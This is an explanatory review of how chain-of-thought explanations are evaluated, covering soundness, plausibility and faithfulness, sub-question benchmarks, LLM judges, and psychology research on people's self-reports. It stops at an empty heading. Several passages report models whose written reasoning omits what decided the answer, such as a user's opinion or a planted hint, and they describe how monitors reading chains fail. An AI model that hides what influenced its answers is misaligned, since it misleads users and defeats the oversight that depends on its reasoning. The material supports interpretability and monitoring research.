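# Evaluating chain-of-thought explanations: the missing answer key for reasoning and the benchmarks built from sub-questions

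## What a chain-of-thought explanation is, and three ways to judge one

A chain of thought (CoT) is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. The model produces text one small piece at a time, and each new piece depends on everything before it, so the model can use earlier steps in later ones. For example, if it has written that two cans of three tennis balls make six balls, it can use that 6 to calculate the total. The steps also look like an explanation of the answer, and many people read them as one.

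*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the final output. It also shows how to get a model to write one without retraining, by adapting few-shot prompting, in which the user places a few solved examples before the new question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. A standard prompt gives only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought prompt also gives the working (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11). Given eight such examples, a large enough model writes out its own working for the next problem. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that an instruction to think step by step can have the same effect.

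### Prompted chains and trained chains

Developers now also train models to write long chains without such a request, usually through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was an early public example. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model of this kind, R1-Zero, produced 16 attempts at each question, and the training algorithm scored each one against the group's average. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to placing the reasoning between a pair of markers that separate it from the answer, but it did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

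During training, R1-Zero's chains grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and began to include checks, fresh starts and remarks such as "wait". They also mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read. DeepSeek-AI therefore started R1's training with samples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style, and added a reward for the share of words in the right language. So R1's chains are readable partly because the company trained the model to write readable ones. Neither the reward for correct answers nor the one for language depends on whether the text matches the model's computation.

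Users do not always see the chain itself. With o1, OpenAI hid the raw chain and displayed a summary written by the model, so users could judge only the summary. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI attributed this decision to user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw chain. Monitoring would let the company "read the mind" of the model, but only "assuming it is faithful and legible".

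Much of a chain's appeal as an explanation comes from its form. It is written in sentences, often in the first person, and comes before the answer. Wei and colleagues called it an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour that suggests how the model might have reached an answer and where it went wrong. In the same sentence they conceded that fully explaining the computations behind an answer remained an open problem. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that much later work repeats the claim of interpretability without this caveat.

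Readers also apply the same rules to a model's text as to any other text, as *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) points out. A reader who sees the same number in steps 3 and 5 concludes that step 3 led to step 5, but the model may not have worked that way. People trust one another's explanations in the same way, although their reports of their own reasoning are unreliable. Training also makes models' explanations of themselves convincing by default, whatever happens inside the model, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024), because models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and then from the ratings of people who reward coherent answers.

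### Soundness, plausibility and faithfulness

A chain is *sound* when its steps are true and each follows from the ones before. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide soundness into groundedness, which is agreement with the information in the question, and validity, which is the absence of errors in the inference. For example, the step "Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded if the question gave the year as 1955, and invalid if the model had just written that he was born in 1879 and lived 76 years. Checking soundness requires only the problem and the chain, and in arithmetic a program can do it. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, use "validity" to mean all of soundness, and they recommend mechanical checks over a judge's impression wherever the subject allows them.

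A chain is *plausible* when it convinces a human reader. The same chain may therefore convince someone reading quickly but not someone who checks each step.

A chain is *faithful* when it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Barez and colleagues make this more precise with conditions from the philosophy of explanation. Each step must matter, so a step fails if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion must depend on the steps rather than on some influence the text omits. The text must also disclose every factor critical to the answer, though it need not mirror each internal operation. Reading a chain cannot show whether it meets these conditions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies. A common proxy is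 to change the input or the written steps and see whether the answer changes.

The sum 36 + 59 = 95 shows how the three properties differ. Suppose a model writes each of the chains below on a different occasion, and that we can see what actually caused each answer, which is rarely possible in practice.

| Chain | What the model writes | What produced the answer | Sound? | Faithful? | Plausible? |
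| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1. 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The answer is 95. | Stored patterns for sums of about this size, with no carrying | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lost carry | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5. 3 + 5 = 8. The answer is 85. | The same digit-by-digit procedure, with no carry | No | Yes | Only to a reader who does not check |
| Rounding | 59 is 1 away from 60. 36 + 60 = 96, and adjusting by 1 gives 97. | A remark in the prompt that the answer is 97 | No | No | Yes, to a quick reader |

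Most people would accept the carrying chain at once, and every line of it is true. It is still a false account of where the 95 came from. Something close to this has happened. Barez and colleagues recount that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the company Anthropic, solved this very sum partly through internal features that work like a lookup table, one of them for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When researchers asked for its method, the model described ordinary carrying. (That was a reply to a follow-up question, whereas the table has the text coming before the answer.)

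The lost-carry chain shows the exact error that led to its wrong answer, so a developer who wants to repair the model learns where to look. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason incorrectly. But they then list soundness among the conditions that jointly make a chain faithful, which seems to contradict this. Nwadike and colleagues say more clearly that a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect.

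The rounding chain adjusts in the wrong direction, because 59 is less than 60 and the sum must therefore be less than 96. The 97 came from the prompt, but the chain does not mention this. Barez and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a right triangle whose sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm add up to 30 cm. If someone adds a line to the prompt giving the total as 32, a model may copy 32 into its last step and its conclusion without mentioning that line.

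A correct final answer does not show that the chain is correct either. In the same triangle, a model may work out the longest side as 16, then add 13 to the other two sides and get the correct perimeter of 30. Following the written steps would give 33, so the model must have got the 13 in some way it did not write down.

### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is older than chain-of-thought prompting. Most later work cites the version that Jacovi and Goldberg gave in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an opinion piece about methods for explaining language-processing programs in general. They credit earlier authors for both terms, and they criticize researchers for confusing the two properties or not saying which one they were testing. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend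 and takes the attached explanation for the program's reasoning. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

Some of their rules for testing apply directly to chains of thought. A test of faithfulness should not rely on people judging an explanation's quality, because anyone who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Such judgements measure plausibility. Their rules also exclude reference labels from people, because those labels show what the model ought to do, and an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well.

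An explanation can also be useful without showing how a model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights parts of its input as the supposed reasons for its decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the program decided. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they define plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model is correct or the explanation is faithful, and call the pursuit of plausibility in AI an ethical issue.

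They also asked for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it differs from the model's reasoning, and they doubted that anyone would ever find a strictly faithful one. The table above can use yes and no only because we stipulated the causes in the example.

Some later papers use "faithful" in a different sense. Lee and Hockenmaier found two senses in use, and judged the more common one to be logical consistency between the text and the question or earlier steps, which is close to soundness. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores faithfulness as internal consistency without hidden shortcuts. The scorer is another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which receives the question, the full response, the correct answer and a rubric, and gives a mark from 1 to 5. It has no access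 to the computation inside the model under test, so it could give the carrying chain a 5 even though the model reached 95 another way. Such a mark is evidence about the text, and another name for it would be less confusing.

### Sub-questions and the reference answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the replies. Scoring requires *ground truth*, the reference used to judge whether an answer or explanation is right or wrong. Ground truth is often easy to get for final answers. DeepSeek-AI could reward R1-Zero automatically because a program can compare the last line of a maths solution with the known result. Explanations can't be checked this way, because two people or two models can give different and equally good explanations of the same answer. Agarwal and colleagues say faithfulness is so hard to evaluate because there are no ground-truth explanations.

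One proposed remedy is to ask about the steps separately. Take the question "What is the capital of the country that hosted the 2016 Summer Olympics?" This is the *main question*: the full question, whose answer depends on several simpler facts or steps. A *sub-question* is a simpler question whose answer should be one step towards it. Here there are two:

- Which country hosted the 2016 Summer Olympics? (Brazil)
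- What is the capital of Brazil? (Brasília)

The set of sub-questions, with their order and dependencies, is a *decomposition* of the main question. Order matters here because nobody can ask the question about Brazil before answering the one about the Olympics. But to answer Wei and colleagues' question of whether a pear would sink in water, a person can look up the densities of a pear and of water in either order before comparing them.

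Both sub-questions about the Olympics are useful because they have short answers that a program can mark, which gives three reference answers instead of one. But there is more than one way to break the question down. Someone else might start from the host city (Rio de Janeiro), ask which country it is in, and then ask for the capital, which makes three sub-questions without any errors. A benchmark that treats the two-question version as the only correct one will mark down this sound chain. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human labels also applies here, because a decomposition written by people reflects how people would approach the question.

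A model can also have a fact without using it. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) distinguishes between what is known and what is used. For example, a translation program may encode the grammatical structure of a sentence but not use it when translating. Similarly, a model that answers "Brazil" to the first sub-question has that fact available, but it may have reached "Brasília" either through that fact or through some association that skipped it. Its answer to the sub-question is the same in both cases, so its score on the sub-questions doesn't show which route it took.

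## Reading sample chains by hand

When Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, they had a key for the final answers but not for the reasoning steps, so they read some of the steps themselves. The chains came from Google's 137-billion-parameter language model LaMDA, working on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. The model solved only 14.3% of these problems even with chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues randomly picked 50 chains that ended in the right answer and 50 that ended in a wrong one.

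Nearly all of the first 50 chains passed. Wei and colleagues report in the main text that two reached the right answer by coincidence, but in an appendix they report only one. (A caption in the same appendix mentions seven imperfect chains, five of which have only small flaws, so two is probably right.) In the example they print, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many are still sunbathing. The model worked out that a third is 12 and answered 12 without subtracting anything, which is correct only because the remaining third is also 12.

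The five chains with small flaws show how much the count depends on the reader. In one, a third of 60 elves quit and the model wrote "60 - 1/3 = 40". In another, it multiplied 20 by 10 and got 2 dollars. A third counts 12 bedroom windows in each of two houses, when 12 is the total for both, and a fourth has the guests eating 14 pieces of pie when 14 pieces remained. Wei and colleagues accepted all of these because a reader can see what the model meant. But each has a line that is false as written, so a program that checked every line would reject four more chains. The sample is also small. If 2 chains in 50 are right by coincidence, the usual 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 14%.

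For the 50 wrong answers, they asked what change would make each chain correct, and sorted the chains by the answer.

| Change needed | Chains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the arithmetic | 4 | 3 × 25 × 8 comes out as 300 instead of 600 |
| Put the right numbers in the equations | 8 | The model multiplies 15 hours by a wage of 30 dollars where it needed the 50 weeks |
| Add one missing step | 11 | It finds that the second recipe has 40 instructions but doesn't add the 20 from the first |
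| Rewrite much of the chain | 27 | It subtracts 30 from 110 coins and takes the result as the number of silver ones |

Almost all of the 27 chains in the last group reflected a misunderstanding of the question, and 8 were also incoherent. Because the sorting showed that some chains failed only on arithmetic, Wei and colleagues passed the model's equations to a Python program, which raised the share of solved problems by about three percentage points.

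They also warned against generalizing from the first 50. It is hard to get the exact number in a maths problem by accident, but much easier to get a multiple-choice or yes/no answer right that way. In one of their yes/no examples, the question is whether Harry Potter can book a flight on Asiana Airlines. The model reasoned that a fictional character can do anything and answered yes. The reference answer was no, but if it had been yes, this chain would have counted as a success.

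The near-perfect score comes from one 2022 model on one kind of question. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tests again, on grade-school maths, whether a model that gives the right answer has also written a valid derivation. If right answers often come with invalid derivations, researchers can't straightforwardly use the text as evidence about how the model reasons.

### Why researchers read examples

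The older automatic method scores a model's explanation by counting the words it shares with a reference explanation written by a person. BLEU and ROUGE, which researchers first used for translations and summaries, count shared single words and short runs of words. The method works badly because equally good explanations can differ in wording.

Suppose the question is whether a stove light is on, and the reference explanation is "The space under the hood is brighter than the surrounding area." A model that writes "A lamp glows above the burners" gives a good reason, but only one of its six words, "the", appears in the reference. A model that copies the reference but changes "brighter" to "darker" matches ten of the eleven words, yet its explanation supports the opposite answer.

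The reference sentence comes from *Towards Reasoning-Aware Explainable VQA* by Vaideeswaran, Gao and colleagues (2022). They ran into this problem with a system that answers questions about images. They added a component that writes a short explanation next to each answer, and tested it on VQA-E, which has one reference explanation per question. The explanations scored 0.33 on BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, and 0.117 on ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words. On a scale of 0 to 1, these look poor.

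They then showed 4,735 of the image-question pairs to paid workers and asked three workers per pair whether the explanation led to the answer. The researchers dropped the 869 pairs on which all three replies differed. On the rest, the majority approved 65% of the system's explanations and 93% of the reference ones. The researchers also printed a valid explanation with a low overlap score and a wrong one with a high score. They concluded that the field needed a better metric and that people would have to judge explanations until it had one.

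The workers' approval is also limited evidence. The system produces its answer and explanation from the same internal representation through separate components, so the written explanation has no influence on the answer. The workers could still approve an explanation because they were judging its plausibility. About 80% of the system's answers were correct, and the workers rejected the explanations for roughly three in ten of those.

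Reading chains by hand also needs no reference explanations, and a few chains fit in one figure of a paper, where any reader can follow them. But readers can miss errors in fluent chains. Wei and colleagues noticed that models much smaller than LaMDA 137B wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly.

### Hand analysis after 2022

Researchers still read chains by hand, usually with more explicit rules. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, took 25 well-known logic puzzles and wrote 149 variants that look familiar but have different answers. They then read 50 chains on the variants, ten from each of five openly available models. They treated each sentence as a step, identified its premise and conclusion, and checked whether the premise was true and whether the conclusion followed.

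This gave five kinds of step: a sound step, a wrong conclusion from a correct premise, a wrong conclusion from a wrong premise, a correct conclusion from a wrong premise (which the researchers call fortuitous correctness), and a restatement of a clue. For failed steps, they also recorded the source of the error, such as a distorted clue, an assumption the puzzle does not support, or a mistake carried over from an earlier step.

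In all five models, between 46% and 51% of the steps were sound and fewer than 6% were fortuitously correct. These shares hardly distinguish the models, although the best, Qwen, got 74 final answers to the puzzles right and the worst, Mistral, got 33. One reason may be that a single bad step can ruin a chain whose other steps are sound, and the percentage of sound steps doesn't show this. The sample was also very small, at ten chains per model.

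Chains have become harder to read. LaMDA's were a few sentences long, while models trained to reason at length can write thousands of words and revise their reasoning several times. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a study in which people tried to diagnose errors in such chains. Some examined the initial plan, others looked for key assumptions or results, and others treated repetition as a sign of errors. Many found the chains too long and repetitive to follow, and they lost the link between premises and conclusions when the model corrected itself or jumped ahead. Instead, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

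Despite these difficulties, much research depends on the assumption that the text of a chain shows how the model reasoned. To estimate how much, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers on the preprint server arXiv that had "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning" in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. The papers dated from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted them into five levels based on excerpts.

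Papers at the first level make no claim about interpretability. Those at the second make one only in passing, and those at the third treat the chain as an explanation to show users. At the fourth level, the method depends on the chain as an account of the model's computation, for instance because the researchers diagnose errors by reading it. At the fifth, a safety argument depends on it. About a fifth of the sample relied on chains in one of these last two ways, with 18.6% of papers at the fourth level and 3.1% at the fifth.

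The share was higher in some sensitive fields, at 14 of 35 papers on medical AI and 14 of 37 on autonomous systems. For law and finance it was 3 of 13, which is too small a sample to say much about. These figures also depend on a language model's reading of excerpts.

### Language models as readers

Reading 50 chains takes a person hours, so many researchers now give the job to a language model. After reading chains themselves, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave GPT-4o their rules, definitions and one worked example. Its error classifications agreed with the human annotators' 71% of the time.

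Pathak and colleagues judged chains on a much larger scale, using GPT-4o-mini to score 13,500 chains from nine models on six benchmarks for about $12. It rated each chain from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, factuality and utility (whether each step helps). The reasoning score is the average of these four ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The Filtered Reasoning Score is the same average over only the 10% of chains in which the model was most confident, as measured by its word probabilities.

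The score picks up differences that accuracy misses. Two models that each solved 63.6% of a set of competition maths problems differed by 16.5 points out of 100 on the filtered score. Another model, Phi-4-Reasoning, often reached the right answer and then kept repeating itself, which the judge marked down heavily.

Pathak and colleagues checked the judge against other models and against people:

| Compared with | Same mark | Within one point |
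| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 75% |
| Ten human annotators | Not given | 78% |

Agreement within one point is a loose standard on a five-point scale, since two raters choosing marks at random would meet it 52% of the time. The judge and the annotators also ranked the chains similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order), which is better evidence of agreement. But only one person marked each chain, so the 78% can't be compared with how often two people would agree.

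The faithfulness mark has a further problem, since the judge sees only the text. If the mark measured something about how the model reached its answer, it should sometimes diverge from the marks for tidy writing, but it hardly ever does. The marks for faithfulness, utility and coherence have rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another. Ranking the nine models by faithfulness alone gives almost the same order as ranking them by all four qualities, and dropping faithfulness from the rubric barely changes the main results. In practice the three marks measure a single quality, roughly how well the argument reads.

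The rubric can penalize a chain for including false starts. In one example, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132 and add 11. The model first listed some factors, chose 4 as the greatest common factor and got 15. It then questioned this answer, used prime factors to get 12, wrote that it was confused, checked twice more and gave the correct answer, 23. The judge gave the chain 2 out of 5 on all four qualities, including faithfulness. The chain deserves a low mark as exposition, but because it records a false start and its correction, it may show more accurately how the model got to 23 than a clean three-line solution would. We can't tell from the text alone, yet the rubric favours the clean solution.

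### Testing the readers

To measure how well people and models read chains, researchers need questions about a chain that have known answers. A team including Daria Ivanova, Riya Tyagi and Neel Nanda built nine tasks from such questions for *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In some tasks, the reader predicts what a model will do next from a partial chain or conversation. In others, the reader decides whether something in the prompt influenced the answer, or how typical an answer is of the model.

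The known answers come from running the model many times. One task is to predict, from the beginning of a chain by the model Qwen3-32B, whether it will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues describe having Qwen continue from the same point 50 times. They labelled the case "yes" if it stopped between 20 and 60 tokens later in at least 45 runs, and "no" if it was still reasoning after 200 tokens in at least 45 runs. They discarded all other cases and balanced the two labels by length, because otherwise a reader could score well by saying "yes" to long chains.

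Most tasks are scored by multiplying the share of true "yes" cases the reader identifies by the share of true "no" cases it identifies. Guessing at random gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and always saying "yes" gives zero. The researchers gave the chains to GPT-5.2 as a monitor, a model that reads another model's chain and reports on it. In the stopping task, it did worse than chance. When given examples from other kinds of question, or tuned on them, it said "yes" in at least 93% of cases, although "yes" was correct in only half.

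This mistake is understandable. In one chain, Qwen solves a problem about ice-cream flavours, arrives at 16, and then checks itself 13 times, each time ending with some version of "therefore, the answer is 16". The researchers also chose moments just before Qwen states an answer, so that every case looks like the end.

Other methods did far better on this task. One uses probes, small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing the text. Given one case of each kind, the probes ranked the "yes" case higher more than 90% of the time, even when their training data contained no maths and the test was all maths puzzles. A simple classifier that uses only word frequencies also beat the monitors. It had the same text as GPT-5.2, so the text contained clues that the monitor missed.

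Two of the tasks come close to testing faithfulness. In one, the model reads a Reddit post about a personal dispute and says whether its writer is in the wrong. The researchers ran each post 50 times without an opinion from the user and 50 times with one stated first, such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." If the opinion raised the rate of agreement by more than 30 percentage points, they attributed the model's agreement on that post to the opinion. The reader has to tell from a single chain whether the opinion had this effect.

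Two printed chains concern a husband who objects to his wife spending time alone with single men. Both weigh personal boundaries against the friends' disapproval. When the user gives no opinion, the model decides that the husband is not in the wrong. When the user says he is in the wrong, the model decides that he is, and its chain never mentions the user's opinion.

On posts of this kind, the best monitor scored 0.83, well above chance. The monitors that did well had seen examples or had their settings tuned on similar posts. When the task changed to judging whether Reddit comments were sarcastic, with the same kind of nudge, both the monitors and the probes fell to about chance. In the other task, the prompt includes a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The monitor without examples dropped from 0.77 to 0.46 on a new kind of question, while the best probe scored 0.67.

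*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* reports that human reviewers did no better overall than the monitors, and that both often scored no better than chance. Trained classifiers, monitors, and a language-model agent with tools for inspecting the model's internals each came first on some tasks. A combination of all the methods, weighted by how each did on familiar data, beat the human reviewers on six of the seven tasks that allowed the comparison.

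These results do not show how often reading fails in general, because the team looked for tasks on which reading would fall short. *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails*, an earlier version with five tasks, notes that giving the chain to a language model is often enough for simple detection. Ivanova and colleagues also tried only GPT-5.2, with a handful of prompts, and they do not claim that every monitor would fail. Some tasks may be too hard for any method. Every method was near chance on unfamiliar questions when predicting from a chain how confident the model would later claim to be.

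### What reading is good for

Reading works best for finding out what kinds of mistake a model makes. Wei and colleagues would not have learned from the share of correct answers alone that a calculator would help. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used their error types to write prompts that improved the models' results on the altered puzzles, though the models still did worse there than on the originals. Both uses work even if the chain isn't a faithful account of the computation, as long as the steps contain the error and fixing it helps.

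Reading a chain can also give a reason to distrust its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents misleading chains that models wrote in reply to ordinary questions without planted hints. These cases were rare, and most chains were faithful and informative. The paper recommends using chains to flag unreliable outputs but not to certify good ones. One false line shows that a chain is unsound, but a chain with no visible error may still leave out whatever decided the answer.

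A suspicious passage can also suggest an experiment. Someone reading the second chain about the husband might notice that it expresses uncertainty and then concludes against him on a weak argument, and suspect that the user's opinion swayed the verdict. More careful reading won't confirm this, but they can test it by removing the opinion from the prompt, running the question again several times and seeing whether the verdict changes.

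## Using human explanations as the answer key

When someone marks chains of thought by hand, the marks depend on that person's unwritten standard. Benchmark builders can make the marking repeatable by asking people to explain the right answers in advance and comparing each model's explanation with theirs. People give explanations readily, and the explanations are usually sensible, but they directly supply only one of the several things that "ground truth for reasoning" can mean.

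### Four meanings of ground truth

Suppose that a person and a model both work out 15 × 12. Nobody disputes that the answer is 180, but a key for the working could record any of the following:

| Possible ground truth | In this case | How to get it | What a match would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The process in the person's head | A calculation, or a memory of the answer | Only by inference | The model works as this person does |
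| The reasons the person reports | "I did ten fifteens and added two more" | Ask | The model's text resembles what people say |
| A valid argument for the answer | Any series of true steps that ends in 180 | Check each step | The chain is sound |
| The process inside the model | Whatever computation produced the 180 | Experiments on the model | The chain is faithful |

A person's explanation can easily be a valid argument without describing how she reached the answer. Someone may remember from school that 15 × 12 is 180 and still tell a questioner that she multiplied 15 by ten and by two and added the results. A model that has learned from many such explanations may write the same sentence but reach 180 in yet another way. If her explanation is the answer key, the model gets full marks, although the text describes neither her process nor its own.

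When a model's answer is wrong, a single answer key also can't test an explanation for both soundness and faithfulness. If the model loses the carry in 36 + 59, for example, a faithful explanation has to include that mistake, which makes the argument invalid.

### What people say about their own reasons

The best-known evidence that reported reasons differ from actual causes comes from psychology. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed earlier experiments and added several small ones. In one, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a store and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

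In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which the researchers had picked to prompt a later answer. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make students answer Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the prompted answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them could recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

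A benchmark that collected explanations would accept any of these. They are relevant and probably true, and for about half of the students who said "Tide" they may even be the real reason, since roughly 10% would have said it without the cue. But they can't explain why more students said it with the cue.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by remembering how they chose. If so, an outsider who knows only the general situation should explain a choice about as well as the person who made it.

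Nisbett and Bellows tested this. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or was someone the reader would soon meet. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what effect such details would have. Because the researchers varied the details at random, they could also calculate the actual effects.

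| Quality | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers' reports matched the outsiders' guesses whether or not the reports were right. Both groups were accurate about intelligence, where people have clear ideas about what should count, and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. On this account, reported reasons are a good guide to what people find plausible, and they are correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

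The evidence has weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and a cue can contribute to an answer while something else matters more. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) concludes that Nisbett and Wilson's review was selective, and that their data do not hold up after allowing for participants responding to what they think the experimenter expects. Other psychologists reanalysed the job-applicant data and found signs that the readers had some access to their own reasoning.

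All these experiments also compare groups, so they can't prove that any particular shopper chose a pair for its position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect false explanations from individuals. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it.

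Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including swaps detected in other ways, such as in an interview afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. In the remaining trials, participants explained a choice they had not made. Three raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real choices.

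Some explanations could not be true, such as saying they chose a blonde woman for her dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looks solemn in the photograph they were handed, so some people were still reporting a real reason. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading on which even explanations of real choices are suspect, but their experiment doesn't establish this because it put people in a very unusual situation. It does show that people can sincerely give a reason that played no part in their choice, and that raters can't pick out such reasons by how confident or detailed they sound. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people still miss the swap when researchers account for attention, engagement and social effects.

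### When think-aloud reports can be trusted

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accept most of these findings but object to the conclusion that people's reports are worthless. In their model, people can report what they are attending to, which is held in short-term memory and can be lost within seconds. People who think aloud while working report this information directly, while those who have to explain afterwards, or are asked about something they never attended to, must infer what is missing.

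People could not have answered many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review from memory. For example, one experimenter told people that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why. They had never compared themselves with the average, so they had no comparison to remember.

Reports made during a task are much more accurate. Dulany and O'Connell repeated a card-sorting experiment and found that people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The team that first ran the experiment had claimed that the rules people stated while sorting did not match how they sorted.

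The two sides also interpret one classic experiment differently. In 1931, Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

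Nisbett and Wilson stress that fewer than a third of Maier's participants mentioned the real hint, even when pressed. Maier also gave some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them credited that one instead. Ericsson and Simon point out that the people who didn't mention the real hint had described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step did mention it. On their account, the people who left it out had no intermediate thoughts to remember. Those who credited the useless hint would then have inferred that it helped them.

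The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people can often describe the intermediate results of a series of mental operations. If someone thinks aloud through 15 × 12 and says "150" and then "30", both sides would take this as good evidence that she had those numbers in mind, but neither would expect her to know why she split the 12 into 10 and 2.

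Think-aloud reports still have gaps. Ericsson and Simon note that people tend to stop talking when a task is very demanding, and that well-practised processes become automatic and leave little to report. A person who knows her twelve times table, for example, will answer 12 × 15 by saying only "180". A step's presence in a report is therefore better evidence than its absence.

Human reports have a narrow use for benchmark builders, because a recording of someone thinking aloud shows which intermediate results that person reached on that occasion. A justification written by an annotator who was given the question and its correct answer doesn't show this. She may never have worked through the problem, and she is choosing reasons that will convince other readers.

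### Different sound routes to the same answer

Even a perfect record of one person's reasoning would make a poor key for someone else's. Here are two ways to work out 15 × 12:

- Split the 12 into 10 + 2. Then 15 × 10 = 150, 15 × 2 = 30, and 150 + 30 = 180.
- Split the 12 into 4 × 3. Then 15 × 4 = 60, and 60 × 3 = 180.

The first route has the intermediate values 150 and 30, and the second has only 60, so they share only the final answer. If the key comes from a person who took the first route, a model that takes the second matches neither intermediate value, even though each of its steps is correct. A model that writes 150, then 30, and then wrongly adds them to get 170 matches both.

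A partial match can also mislead. A third person might double the 15 and halve the 12, which gives 30 × 6 = 180. This chain contains the 30 from the key, but multiplies it by 6 instead of adding it to 150. A program that looks for matching values would give half marks for a coincidence. Benchmark builders can accept several reference solutions, but this helps only with solutions that someone thought of beforehand.

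Explanations in ordinary language vary even more, because people differ in their wording as well as their reasons. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, mention a team that wrote new explanations for some of the commonsense questions in the CoS-E dataset. The new explanations had a very low BLEU score against the originals. This is weak evidence that the reasoning differed, because BLEU only measures shared wording and other researchers have called the CoS-E explanations noisy. But one person's explanation would still score badly on BLEU if the other person's were the answer key.

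### Human rationales as a gold standard

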